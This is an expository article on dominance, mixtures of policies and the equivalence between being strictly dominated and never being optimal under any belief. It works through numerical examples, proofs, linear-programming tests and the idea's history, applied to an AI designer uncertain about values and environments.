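# Discarding AI policies that no belief or value function would favour: dominance, mixtures and their limits

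## Options, uncertainty and dominance

In decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, one option dominates another if it does better however the facts turn out. A decision maker can reject a dominated option without first deciding what to believe about those facts. Economists use the idea to predict which insurance plans and moves in a game a rational person will avoid, and statisticians use it to compare rules for drawing conclusions from data.

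The same idea helps someone designing an AI system. The designer has to choose a policy, which is a rule that specifies what the system does after every possible history of observations and actions. The designer may be unsure which values the system should serve or how its environment will respond. Dominance rules out some policies without settling either question, and it rules out more if each policy is compared with random mixtures of policies as well as with single policies.

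Take a designer with three policies, T, M and B, and two candidate value functions. A value function scores how well things go; research on sequential decisions usually writes it as a reward function, which scores each step. Call it state L if the first value function is the right one and state R if the second is. A *state* here means one full specification of whatever is uncertain. The payoffs come from an example that Cheng and Börgers (2023), in *Dominance and Optimality*, give for a player unsure of an opponent's move:

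| Policy | Pays in L | Pays in R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 1 |
| M | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 1 | 0 |

T beats M in R and loses to it in L, and B does the reverse, so no single policy beats M in both states. But if the designer tosses a fair coin and runs T on heads and B on tails, the expected payoff is 0.5 in both states, higher than M's payoff in either. This mixture does better than M under both value functions, so the designer can reject M without deciding which value function is right.

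### Payoff vectors, beliefs and mixtures

An option is anything the designer can choose. Its *payoff vector* lists its payoff in each state: (0, 1) for T, (0.4, 0.4) for M and (1, 0) for B. With two states, each vector is a point in the plane.

A *belief* is a probability distribution over states. Here it is described by one number, the probability p of L. An option's *expected payoff* under a belief is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of its state. This is 1 − p for T, p for B and 0.4 for M. Since the larger of p and 1 − p is always at least 0.5, either T or B beats M by at least 0.1 at every belief.

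A *mixture* is a lottery over options with fixed probabilities, drawn before acting. If the lottery picks T with probability λ and B otherwise, its payoff vector is (1 − λ, λ). This beats M in both states whenever λ is strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, so the fair coin is only one example.

On a graph, these mixtures fill the segment from T to B, and M lies below it. A set of points is *convex* if it contains the segment between any two of its points. The payoff vectors of all mixtures of a finite list of options form a convex set, in this case the triangle with corners at T, M and B.

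A belief takes a weighted average across the columns of one row, with weights that describe the designer's uncertainty. A mixture averages down the rows within one column, using weights the designer chooses. Because both operations are weighted sums, a mixture that beats an option in each state also beats it under every belief. Cheng and Börgers make this point in general form. A designer can therefore test for dominance by checking only the columns of the table, without checking the infinitely many beliefs over them.

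### Ways an option can compare with the rest

Write u(x, s) for the payoff of option x in state s. Option x is *strictly dominated* if there are other options x₁, …, xₙ and non-negative weights λ₁, …, λₙ that sum to 1 such that

λ₁u(x₁, s) + … + λₙu(xₙ, s) > u(x, s) for every state s.

Option x is *weakly dominated* if the left side is at least as large as the right in every state and larger in at least one. Every strictly dominated option is therefore also weakly dominated. If the two sides are equal in every state, x is *redundant*, because a lottery over other options gives the same expected payoff in each state.

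An option is *potentially optimal* if it is best or tied for best under at least one belief, and *uniquely optimal* if it is strictly better than every other option under at least one belief. The table below keeps T and B fixed and replaces M with different options, one at a time.

| Third option | Pays in L | Pays in R | Against mixtures of T and B | Best for which beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
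| M | 0.4 | 0.4 | strictly dominated | none |
| W | 1 | −0.2 | weakly but not strictly dominated | p = 1 only, tied with B |
| E | 0.5 | 0.5 | redundant | p = 0.5 only, tied with T and B |
| H | 0.7 | 0.7 | neither dominated nor redundant | p from 0.3 to 0.7 |

W pays the same as B in L and less in R. No lottery over T and B can pay more than 1 in L, so nothing strictly dominates W, and a designer who is certain of L has no reason to prefer B to W. If R has any positive probability, however small, B is better. E is optimal at only one belief, where it ties with at least one other option. H lies above the segment from T to B, so no mixture of the two pays as much in both states, and H is uniquely optimal for every p strictly between 0.3 and 0.7.

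In the table, the strictly dominated option, M, is also the only one that no belief favours. In any finite problem, an option is strictly dominated exactly when no belief favours it. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) gives this theorem for two-player games. The theorem holds only if mixtures of options count as dominating, because no single option dominates M even though M is never best.

### Values and environments in one table

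The columns, which so far have stood for value functions, can equally stand for environments. The standard model of a sequential problem is a Markov decision process, in which the agent's current situation and action determine its reward and the probabilities of the next situation. (Papers on these processes call the situations "states", which are not the states of the payoff table.) *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) considers several such models that share their situations and actions but may differ in rewards, transition probabilities, or both. A policy has one expected return in each model, and these returns form its payoff vector. The vector does not record whether two entries differ because the values differ or because the environments do.

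One of his examples has uncertainty about the environment alone. An agent can take action a or action b. In the first model, a secures a return of 1 and b leaves the agent where it was, free to try again. In the second model, b secures a return of 4 and a leaves the agent where it was. A return secured one step later counts half. Four policies then have these vectors:

- always a: (1, 0)
- a, then b: (1, 2)
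- b, then a: (0.5, 4)
- always b: (0, 4)

The second policy weakly dominates the first, and the third weakly dominates the fourth, because switching after a failed action does no harm in the model where the first action works. The choice between the two policies that switch depends on belief, because starting with a is better only if the first model has a probability above 0.8.

When the designer is uncertain only about values, the environment stays fixed and the reward function varies. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, study a designer who has a set of feasible reward functions, narrowed down by a user's answers, observation of the user's behaviour or expert advice. If the designer is uncertain about both values and the environment, each column pairs a value function with an environment. Two value functions and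 three environments give six columns, and a belief over the six can treat value functions and environments as related, for instance by giving the second value function more weight in one environment than in another.

Columns can also stand for people, as when Cheng and Börgers describe a social planner who maximises a weighted sum of individual utilities. The weights play the same role in the calculation as probabilities do elsewhere. A designer may likewise interpret the weight on a value function as the probability that it is correct or as the importance it deserves.

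### Units of value

If the designer is uncertain only about the environment, every column of payoffs comes from the same value function and so has the same units. With two value functions, the designer must decide how a gain of 1 under the first compares with a gain of 1 under the second, because an expected payoff adds the two together. Neither function determines this comparison. Grand-Clément notes that, in a single decision process, multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

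Money can sometimes serve as a common scale. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, describe a public transport system that should reduce both commuters' delays and pollution. Economists can estimate the cost of lost working time, and the operator pays for pollution by buying credits at a market price. Where no such price exists, the designer has to choose a scale and state it.

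The choice of units does not affect dominance. Suppose the designer decides that a unit of the second value function is worth ten times as much, and so multiplies column R by 10. T now scores 10 in that state, M scores 4 and the fair coin scores 5, so the coin still beats M in both columns. The factor multiplies both sides of the inequality for that state and cancels. Each column can have its own positive factor. It can also have its own added constant, which cancels because the weights of a mixture sum to 1. Potentially optimal options also remain potentially optimal, provided the designer admits every belief, because a change in p can offset the change of unit.

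The choice among the remaining policies is more sensitive to scale. T and B tie at p = 0.5 on the original scale and at p = 10/11 after the change. A designer who thinks the two value functions equally likely was indifferent before the change but now prefers T, whose expected value is 5 against 0.5 for B. A designer can therefore delete M before settling the exchange rate between the two value functions, but will usually need that rate to choose among the rest.

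Nonlinear transformations can change which options are dominated. If we replace every payoff in the original table with its square root, T and B keep their payoffs, M rises to about 0.63 in each state, and the coin stays at 0.5, so M is no longer dominated. The payoffs must therefore be utilities in the strict sense, numbers whose averages correctly rank lotteries. The freedom to rescale columns does not extend to numbers that only put outcomes in order.

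### What "safely discard" means

A designer can *safely discard* an option if, for every belief, an expected-utility maximiser can achieve as high an expected payoff with the remaining options as with all the original ones. Cheng and Börgers call a set of options "sufficient" if it contains a best option in every situation the decision maker may face. If each belief counts as a situation, discarding is safe when the remaining options are sufficient.

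If a mixture dominates an option, its expected payoff is at least as high as that option's under any belief. The mixture's expected payoff is an average of the expected payoffs of the options in the lottery, so at least one of them must also do at least as well as the dominated option. The designer therefore never has to toss the coin. With M discarded, the designer chooses B if p exceeds 0.5 and T if p is lower.

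Requiring the options we keep to be sufficient whatever the belief is demanding, as another example from Cheng and Börgers shows. Four options have payoffs (0, 2), (1, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 1) in two possible states. Someone who always learns the state before choosing could keep only the first and third options and would get 2 every time. Someone who has to choose while the states are equally likely would get an expected payoff of 1 from either of those options, but 1.5 from the second or fourth. For a designer who may remain uncertain, the safe pair to keep is the second and fourth.

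Safety in this sense concerns expected payoffs, and particular outcomes can still disappoint. If the designer discards M, runs T and the first value function turns out to be right, the payoff is 0, where M would have given 0.4. A decision maker who cares about the guaranteed minimum of a single policy, rather than expected utility, could reasonably want to keep M. Whether M can be discarded also depends on which other policies are available. If T is removed, M beats B whenever p is below 0.4, so discarding M is safe only while both T and B are available.

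Discarding policies that no belief or value function would favour shortens the list of options before anyone has settled which beliefs or values to use. Roijers and colleagues describe planners that remove every policy that no weighting of the objectives would favour, then show the rest to the users. People often find it easier to choose among actual alternatives than to state weights for hypothetical trade-offs.

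### "Nondominated" in other papers

The literature uses this vocabulary inconsistently. Regan and Boutilier call a policy "nondominated" if it is optimal, ties allowed, for some feasible reward function. This is equivalent to potential optimality, because in a fixed environment a belief over reward functions ranks policies exactly as the weighted average of those functions does, and the feasible set in their model contains all such averages. Roijers and colleagues likewise call policies "undominated" if they are best for some weights, and *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) keeps this usage. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) require the policy's pattern of visits to be strictly better than every other for some reward function and discount rate, which corresponds to unique optimality. *Distributional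 Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) is closer to the sense adopted here, since one of its solution sets consists of the policies that no mixture dominates, but it compares whole distributions of returns.

Whether a policy counts as dominated can depend on the definition. W is "nondominated" by Regan and Boutilier's definition because it ties for best when L is certain, even though B is never worse than W and is better in R. Pareto dominance, as defined in Roijers and colleagues' survey, compares one policy with one other. If T, M and B are the only policies available, M, by contrast, is on the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other single policy dominates, even though no belief makes it the best choice.

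## The equivalence theorem for finite problems

With finitely many options and states, an option is potentially optimal (optimal under some belief about the states) if and only if no mixture of the other options has a higher expected payoff in every state.

This means that for every policy that no belief favours, a designer can point to a mixture that dominates it. The theorem also limits what dominance can rule out. Cheng and Börgers ask whether predictions based on dominance could be narrowed further and still hold whatever the decision maker believes. This is impossible if every undominated option is best in some situation. A policy that survives the test is best, or tied for best, under some belief, so a designer who rejects it needs either an opinion about beliefs or a rule for breaking ties.

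Most proofs of the theorem come from game theory, where the options are one player's strategies and the states are the other players' possible moves. Game theorists call a potentially optimal strategy a "best response" to some belief, or "justifiable", the term used in *Justifiability and Dominance* (Battigalli, 2026).

### The easy direction and the hard one

The easy direction follows from the earlier averaging argument. If a mixture beats x in every state, then at any belief at least one option in the mixture beats x, so x is not best at any belief.

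The converse is harder to prove. If x is best at no belief, then some other option beats it at each belief, but that option may vary with the belief. Let p be the probability of state L. When M pays 0.4, B beats it for p above 0.4 and T beats it for p below 0.6, but neither beats it at every p. Dominance requires the same mixture to beat x at every belief.

*Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) describes this step as swapping the quantifiers, from "for every belief there is a mixture that beats x" to "there is a mixture that beats x for every belief". Such a swap is usually invalid, just as every lock can have a key without one key opening every lock. It is valid here because expected payoffs are weighted sums and the sets of beliefs and mixtures are both convex.

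Two of the proofs below use the separating hyperplane theorem. By this theorem, if two convex sets have no point in common, a flat surface can be placed between them. In the plane, the surface is a straight line. It is described by a list of weights, one for each axis, such that the weighted sum of the coordinates is the same everywhere on the surface. The weights give the direction perpendicular to the surface. In one proof they are the probabilities of a mixture, and in the other they are a belief.

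### Fishburn's proof: constructing the mixture

Cheng and Börgers take their method from a 1975 paper by Peter Fishburn. They assume that x is not best under any belief and construct a mixture that dominates x.

In the example with M at 0.4, T's advantage over M at belief p is (1 − p) − 0.4, or 0.6 − p, and B's advantage is p − 0.4. We can plot these two advantages as a point, with T's on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. As p runs from 0 to 1, the point moves along a straight segment from (0.6, −0.4) to (−0.4, 0.6).

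M is best at a belief exactly when neither rival has a positive advantage, which puts the point in the lower-left quarter of the plane, including its edges. The two advantages always add up to 0.2, so at least one is always positive and no point on the segment lies in that quarter. With more rivals, the corresponding region is called the non-positive orthant, the set of points with no positive coordinate.

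A line therefore fits between the segment and the quarter. Their nearest points are (0.1, 0.1) on the segment and the quarter's corner, (0, 0). The line midway between these points, perpendicular to the path joining them, weights both coordinates equally. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.5 on T and 0.5 on B, which is the fair coin. Its advantage over M is 0.5(0.6 − p) + 0.5(p − 0.4) = 0.1 at every belief. A slightly tilted line still separates the two sets and gives another mixture that dominates M.

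The general argument has the same steps. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the other options. Each belief q gives a vector whose i-th entry is the expected payoff of xᵢ minus that of x under q. Let C be the set of these vectors.

1. C is convex, because averaging two beliefs averages the two vectors of advantages. It is also closed and bounded, because it consists of all weighted averages of finitely many points, one for each state.
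2. If x is best at no belief, C has no point in common with the non-positive orthant.
3. The separating hyperplane theorem, in its strict form for a closed and bounded set, then supplies weights λ₁, …, λₙ and a number ε. The weighted sum of coordinates is below ε throughout the orthant and above ε throughout C.
4. The orthant contains the origin, where the sum is 0, so ε is positive.
5. No weight is negative. If λ₁ were, moving far enough in the negative direction along the first axis would stay inside the orthant but push the weighted sum above ε.
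6. The weights are not all zero, so dividing them by their total turns them into probabilities. The mixture with these probabilities has a positive advantage over x at every belief, including the beliefs that are certain of one state. It therefore beats x in every column of the table.

If M's payoff rises to 0.7, the points become (0.3 − p, p − 0.7). The segment now passes through the lower-left quarter between p = 0.3 and p = 0.7, the beliefs at which M is best, so no line can separate the two sets. If M's payoff is 0.5, the segment touches the quarter only at the corner, when p = 0.5. Equal weights then give an advantage of 0 at every belief, so the coin always matches M, and M is redundant.

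### The classical proof: constructing the belief

The more familiar proof works in the opposite direction, assuming that no mixture strictly dominates x and constructing a belief at which x is best. *A Primer on Strategic Games* credits it to Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, whose textbook *Game Theory* appeared in 1991. The axes are now the states, and the points are payoff vectors.

Let M have a payoff of 0.7 in both states. The payoff vectors of all mixtures of T, M and B fill the triangle with corners (0, 1), (0.7, 0.7) and (1, 0). The vectors better than M in both states fill the region above and to the right of (0.7, 0.7), excluding its edges. Both sets are convex, and they don't overlap because no mixture beats M in both states. Any line that separates them must pass through (0.7, 0.7), where the triangle touches the boundary of the other region.

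One such line contains the points whose coordinates add up to 1.4. Its weights are equal, so it corresponds to the belief p = 0.5, at which M has an expected payoff of 0.7 and T and B have 0.5 each. The line can also tilt around M's corner and still separate the two sets, as long as T and B stay on or below it. This requires 1 − p ≤ 0.7 and p ≤ 0.7. At p = 0.3 the line runs through T, and at p = 0.7 it runs through B. The separating lines therefore correspond to the beliefs from 0.3 to 0.7, the same interval as in Fishburn's picture.

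In general, let V be the set of payoff vectors of all mixtures, and let G be the set of vectors that exceed x's payoff in every state. V includes mixtures that give some probability to x itself. This makes no difference, because if such a mixture beats x in every state, so does the mixture left after removing x and rescaling the other probabilities. If no mixture dominates x, then V and G are disjoint. The separating hyperplane theorem then gives a weight for each state and a number d such that the weighted sum of payoffs is at least d for every vector in G and at most d for every vector in V.

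No weight can be negative, because the coordinates of points in G can grow without limit, and a negative weight would eventually bring the weighted sum below d. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights form a belief. G contains points arbitrarily close to x's payoff vector, so the expected payoff of x at this belief is at least d. Every other option has an expected payoff of at most d, so x is best.

When M yields 0.4, this construction fails, as it should. The better region contains (0.5, 0.5), the payoff vector of the coin, so it overlaps the triangle and no line separates them. When M yields 0.5, M lies on the segment from T to B, and the only separating line runs along that segment, with p = 0.5.

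The two proofs use different numbers of dimensions. For a designer with three policies and six pairs of value function and environment, Fishburn's proof uses two dimensions, one for each alternative to x, while the classical proof uses six, one for each pair. Both proofs work in a finite problem. Cheng and Börgers prefer Fishburn's because its number of dimensions stays finite when there are finitely many options but infinitely many situations.

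### The minimax form

The theorem can also be stated as an equation between two numbers, which shows by how much an option is dominated or how far it is from being dominated. The entries below are the gains from using T or B instead of M when M yields 0.4.

| Replacement for M | Gain in L | Gain in R |
|---|---|---|
| T | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | −0.4 |

Suppose a designer wants a mixture with the largest guaranteed gain, meaning the largest gain in its worst state. The fair coin gains 0.1 in both states, and any other mixture gains less in one of them. Now suppose that somebody who wants to defend M looks for the belief at which its best rival has the smallest advantage. At p = 0.5 both rivals are ahead by 0.1, and at any other belief one of them is further ahead. The two searches arrive at the same number, and they do so in every finite problem:

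max over mixtures of (min over states of the gain over x) = min over beliefs of (max over other options of the expected gain over x).

The left side can never be larger than the right, which is a quantitative version of the easy direction. If a mixture gains at least g in every state, it also gains at least g on average under any belief, so at least one option in the mixture must gain at least g on average under that belief.

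Equality follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies to finite zero-sum games. In these games, one player's gain is the other's loss, and players may randomise. The largest average gain that one player can guarantee equals the smallest average gain to which the other can limit them. Here one player picks a replacement for x and an imaginary opponent picks the state, with the opponent's probabilities over states forming a belief.

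The hard direction of the theorem follows from the equation. If x is not best at any belief, then at every belief its best rival has a positive advantage over it. This advantage varies continuously over a closed and bounded set of beliefs, so it has a smallest value, which is also positive. By the equation, some mixture beats x by at least that much in every state. Pacuit and Roy (2025), in *Supplement to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, prove the same result using an equilibrium of the game, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. Some rival beats x at the opponent's equilibrium belief, so the game has a positive value, and the other player's equilibrium mixture beats x by at least that value in every state.

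The equation depends on randomisation. If the designer must choose either T or B, the best guarantee is −0.4. If the opponent must choose a single state, the better reply gains 0.6. When the designer can choose a mixture and the opponent can choose a belief over states, both values become 0.1.

If M yields 0.7 instead, every gain in the table falls by 0.3 and the common value is −0.2. Mixing T and B can then guarantee at best a loss of 0.2 relative to M, and at p = 0.5 M beats both by 0.2. If M yields 0.5, the common value is 0. In general, a positive value means that some mixture strictly dominates x, and a negative value means that x is uniquely optimal at some belief. If the value is zero, x is still potentially optimal, but it ties with another option at every belief that makes it best.

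The number also measures how far a policy is from the threshold for being potentially optimal. M at 0.7 could lose up to 0.2 in both states and remain potentially optimal, whereas M at 0.4 would need an extra 0.1 in both states to reach the threshold. The size of this margin depends on the units chosen for each value function, but its sign does not. If we multiply column R by 10, as in the earlier change of units, the margin for M at 0.4 rises from 0.1 to about 0.18.

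Battigalli proves the theorem from the same equation but lets the mixture include x itself. Replacing x with itself gains nothing, so his value is never below 0, and it is 0 for M whether M's payoff is 0.5 or 0.7. His version still separates justifiable options from dominated ones, but the margin of −0.2 appears only if the mixture excludes x.

The weights in the mixture need not be equal, as they are in this example. *Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory* (Long, 2024) gives a game in which three options have payoffs (6, 0), (2, 5) and (3, 3) in two states. Plotting each option's expected payoff against the probability q of the first state gives the lines 6q, 5 − 3q and 3. The higher of the two sloping lines is lowest where they cross, at q = 5/9, where both equal 10/3. At every belief, the constant option is therefore at least 1/3 worse than the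 better of the other two. The corresponding mixture puts probability 1/3 on the first option and 2/3 on the second, and its expected payoff is 10/3 in both states.

### How many options the mixture needs

Long proves that if a mixture dominates an option, so does some mixture of no more options than there are states. With two candidate value functions and a known environment, for example, if a mixture dominates a policy, then one other policy or a mixture of two also dominates it. This limit stays the same even if the designer has thousands of policies to choose from.

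With two states, we can see the reason by drawing beliefs as a line from 0 to 1. Any rival that beats x somewhere does so on the whole line, on a stretch that reaches the left end, or on a stretch that reaches the right end. If these stretches together cover the line, one or two of them are enough, either a single stretch that covers everything or the longest stretch from each end.

For m states, Long uses Johann Radon's theorem that any m + 1 points in a space of m − 1 dimensions can be divided into two groups so that some weighted average of one group equals some weighted average of the other. Beliefs over m states form such a space. Suppose x is best at no belief, we have removed every rival we can while keeping this true, and more than m rivals are left. Each of them must then have a belief at which it alone beats x, since otherwise we could have removed it too.

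By Radon's theorem, we can divide these beliefs into two groups so that some belief r is an average of the beliefs in each group. A rival whose own belief is in one group does not beat x at any belief in the other group, so it does not beat x at any average of them, including r. This holds for every rival, so none of them beats x at r, which contradicts the assumption that x is best nowhere. At most m rivals are therefore enough to beat x at every belief, and applying the equivalence theorem to x and those rivals alone gives a mixture of them that dominates x.

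If any mixture dominates an option, then some mixture within the limit does, though larger mixtures may dominate it too. In one of Long's examples, with two states and five options, a mixture of three options can dominate another, but mixing only two of those three, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, is enough.

### Why comparisons between single options are not enough

If dominance had to come from a single option, the easy direction would still hold but the hard one would fail. M is a counterexample whenever its payoff is the same in both states and is at least 0 but less than 0.5, as it is at 0.4.

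*Rationalizability* (Dean, 2017) gives a case with larger stakes. Two options pay (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and a third pays 0 in both states. The third avoids any loss, and neither of the others is better in both states. But an even mixture of the two risky options has an expected payoff of 0.5 in each state. At every belief, then, at least one of them has an expected payoff of 0.5 or more, so an expected-utility maximiser never chooses the option that pays 0.

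Without mixtures, each proof fails at a specific step. In the classical proof, the payoff vectors of single options are separate points, so they do not form a convex set. The region better than M can then contain none of these points even though no line separates it from all of them. In Fishburn's proof, the separating line has to give positive weight to both T and B. In the minimax equation, the left side falls from 0.1 to −0.4 and no longer equals the right.

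Mixtures do not affect the other half of the theorem, which concerns whether an option is best at some belief. Battigalli proves that a mixture maximises expected payoff at a belief only if every option in it does. Adding the fair coin to the designer's list as a fourth policy would therefore leave the beliefs at which M is best unchanged, but it would change the dominance test, because a single policy on the list would then dominate M.

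An option can also be a corner of the set of achievable payoffs even though no belief favours it. In one of Battigalli's examples, an option yields (1, 1) across two states, while the others yield (4, 1), (1, 4), (4, 0) and (2, 2). The (1, 1) option is a corner, so no mixture of the others reproduces it, but (2, 2) beats it in both states. An even mixture of (4, 1) and (1, 4) yields 2.5 in each state, which beats (2, 2). Beliefs have no negative weights, so they can only favour options on the upper-right edge of the set.

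### Wald, Pearce and Bernheim

The idea of an undominated option is older than the theorem. *The comparative statics of dominance* (2025) traces it to Vilfredo Pareto in social choice (1906), Émile Borel in game theory (1921) and Abraham Wald in statistics (1939). Much of the work since then has been on the conditions under which every undominated option is best for some belief.

Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, compared statistical procedures, which are rules for turning data into decisions. Each procedure has a risk, or expected loss, that depends on the unknown truth. Wald considered the procedures that are best for some prior, meaning a belief held before seeing the data. He showed that, under weak conditions, any procedure outside this class has a counterpart inside it whose risk is no higher whatever the truth. This resembles the hard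 direction of the theorem for finite problems, but that theorem guarantees an improvement in every state, while Wald's counterpart may only match the procedure it replaces.

Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, first proved general results and then applied them to statistics. According to Battigalli, Wald's proof relied on von Neumann's theorem. Wald's 1950 book of the same title presents theorems on complete classes of strategies before it turns to the statistical theory. A class is complete if every strategy outside it is dominated by one inside. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, studied the case with finitely many possible distributions and decisions. Their paper is the closest of these works to the setting here.

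Game theorists arrived at the result while asking what players' rationality alone implies about their choices. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, proved as a lemma that a strategy in a finite two-player game is strictly dominated by a mixture exactly when it is a best response to no belief. He used the existence of equilibria in zero-sum games, so his proof is a form of the minimax argument. A companion lemma covers weak dominance. Zimper (2005), in *Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies*, reports that Fudenberg and Tirole later suggested the separating hyperplane theorem as a shortcut.

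Bernheim (1984) independently developed the same account of rational play in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, which appeared in the same issue of *Econometrica*. The article does not contain the proof by separating hyperplanes that Long credits to him. Bernheim states in one sentence that, with two players, deleting strategies that are never best responses is equivalent to deleting strictly dominated ones. He refers readers to the statistician Thomas Ferguson for the relation between dominance and decisions that are best for some belief.

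Battigalli now calls the theorem the "Wald–Pearce Lemma" and jokes that Pearce was the last to discover it. The joint name is fair, because the general idea and the minimax method were Wald's, and the exact statement about strict dominance in finite games is Pearce's.

### Beliefs that treat values and environments as independent

Bernheim limits his claim to two players because, with three or more, he requires each player to treat the others' choices as independent. This rules out some beliefs, so some strategies that are not strictly dominated are not best under any remaining belief. Dean avoids the problem by allowing beliefs in which the opponents' choices are correlated.

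A designer who is unsure about both values and the environment meets the same issue. Let there be two value functions, V1 and V2, two environments, E1 and E2, and four policies:

| Policy | V1 and E1 | V1 and E2 | V2 and E1 | V2 and E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| G | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| K | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

Suppose the designer gives V1 probability a and E1 probability b, and treats the two as independent. F beats X if a + b > 1, and G beats X if a + b < 1. If a + b = 1, K's expected payoff is 1 − 3a(1 − a), which is at least 0.25. So X is never the best policy under a belief that treats V1 and E1 as independent.

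Now suppose the designer assigns probability one half to V1 and E1 holding together, and one half to V2 and E2 holding together. Then F and G have expected payoffs of 0 and K has −0.5, so X ties for best. By the easy direction of the theorem, no mixture strictly dominates X.

The theorem fails for independent beliefs because they do not form a convex set. Certainty of V1 and E1 is an independent belief, and so is certainty of V2 and E2, but their average is the linked belief under which X is best. A designer who insists on independence can still safely delete every dominated policy, since a dominated policy is not best under any belief. But the dominance test will keep some policies, such as X, that this designer would never choose.

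## Testing options and deleting them one at a time

In a finite problem, every option either has a mixture that strictly dominates it or a belief that makes it best. To use this result, a designer has to find the mixture or the belief. A graph is enough for two states and a few policies. For problems too large to graph, such as six states and a thousand policies, the designer can use linear programming. A linear program maximises or minimises a weighted sum of unknown numbers, subject to limits on other weighted sums of those numbers. Standard software can solve programs with many thousands of unknowns.

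### A program that tests one option

To test option x against the other options x₁, …, xₙ, Etessami, in *Algorithmic Game Theory and Applications Lecture 8*, uses a program whose unknowns are the weights λ₁, …, λₙ of a mixture and one further number, y:

maximise y, subject to

- λ₁u(x₁, s) + … + λₙu(xₙ, s) ≥ u(x, s) + y for every state s
- λ₁ + … + λₙ = 1, with no weight negative.

The number y is a gain over x that the mixture guarantees in every state. Linear programs cannot contain strict inequalities, so the program maximises y. Some mixture is strictly better than x in every state exactly when the largest possible y is positive. Etessami requires y to be at least 0. Without that requirement, the program always has a solution, and its optimum, written y* below, is the common value in the minimax equation.

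Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with one unknown for each constraint of the original. If either program has an optimum, so does the other, and the two optima are equal. In this case the unknowns of the dual are a belief q and a number z:

minimise z, subject to

- the expected payoff of xᵢ under q, minus that of x, is at most z for every other option xᵢ
- the probabilities in q sum to 1, with none negative.

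At the solution, z is the advantage of x's best rival at the belief where that advantage is smallest. Most solvers report the solutions of both programs together, so the designer gets a certificate whatever the result, and anyone can check it without trusting the solver. If y* is positive, the certificate is a mixture, which can be checked by computing one weighted average per state. If y* is zero or negative, the certificate is a belief at which x is best, which can be checked by computing one expected payoff per option.

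The three options in Long's example, which he calls U, M and D, illustrate both programs. This M is not the policy M of the earlier tables.

| Option | Pays in L | Pays in R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 6 | 0 |
| M | 2 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 3 |

D can be tested against a mixture with weight w on U and 1 − w on M, which gains 4w − 1 over D in L and 2 − 5w in R. The first gain is positive when w is above 1/4 and the second when w is below 2/5, so the mixture dominates D for any w strictly between 1/4 and 2/5. The smaller gain is largest when the two are equal, at w = 1/3. This is the mixture given earlier, which pays 10/3 in each state, 1/3 more than D.

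The dual gives the belief found earlier, p = 5/9, where p is the probability of L. At this belief, U and M each have an average gain of 1/3 over D, so every mixture of them does too. No mixture can therefore guarantee a gain above 1/3, because it would then also gain more than 1/3 on average at this belief.

When the designer tests U, the best replacement is D alone, which yields 3 less than U in L, so y* = −3. The dual solution is the belief that L is certain, under which U yields 6, D yields 3 and M yields 2. Testing M gives y* = −2, and the dual solution is the belief that R is certain. The designer can therefore delete D and keep U and M, with a certificate for each decision.

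A negative y* also limits the loss from deleting an option that some belief favours. If y* is −0.01, some mixture falls short of x by at most 0.01 in every state, so at every belief some other option falls short of x by no more than that. A designer with a very long list might accept this loss to shorten it, but such losses can add up over repeated deletions, and their size depends on the units chosen for each value function.

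Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Complexity of (Iterated) Dominance*, use a different program for strict dominance. They add a constant to all payoffs to make them positive, then find the smallest total weight on the other options that gives at least x's payoff in every state. The weights need not add up to 1. If the smallest total is below 1, x is strictly dominated, because giving the unused weight to any option raises the payoff in every state. Adding 1 to each payoff in Long's example gives U (7, 1), M (3, 6) and D (4, 4). Weights of 4/13 on U and 8/13 on M total 12/13 and give a payoff of exactly 4 in both states, so D is strictly dominated.

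Conitzer and Sandholm prove that a single program of this kind can determine whether a mixture dominates an option in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the payoff table. For sequential policies, the table can be too large to write down, and other search procedures are used instead.

### Ties

The next table gives the test results for D and for W, E and H from the opening section. The rivals of W, E and H are T (0, 1) and B (1, 0). The last column gives the belief from the dual program.

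| Option tested | Payoffs | y* | Mixture found | Probability of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | (3, 3) | 1/3 | 1/3 U, 2/3 M | 5/9 |
| W | (1, −0.2) | 0 | B alone | 1 |
| E | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | half T, half B | 1/2 |
| H | (0.7, 0.7) | −0.2 | half T, half B | 1/2 |

For W and E, y* is exactly zero and both certificates exist. Some belief makes the option best, and some mixture does at least as well in every state. Such an option is either weakly dominated, like W, or redundant, like E.

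If y* is negative, as for H, no mixture of the other options does as well as x in every state, so x is neither weakly dominated nor redundant. At the dual belief, x beats every rival by at least |y*|. Hence an option is uniquely optimal at some belief exactly when it is neither weakly dominated nor redundant. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) states the same result for finite problems but calls both kinds of option "redundant".

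Cheng and Börgers prove a more general version, which requires finitely many options, a convex set of beliefs and expected payoffs that are linear in the belief. They show why convexity matters with four options whose payoffs in two states are (0, 2), (1, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 1). Someone who always learns the state before choosing has only two possible beliefs, certainty of one state or of the other. Two options tie for best at each belief, so no option is uniquely optimal, although the second and fourth are neither weakly dominated nor redundant. If the decision maker may also be unsure of the state, each of these two options is uniquely optimal at some belief.

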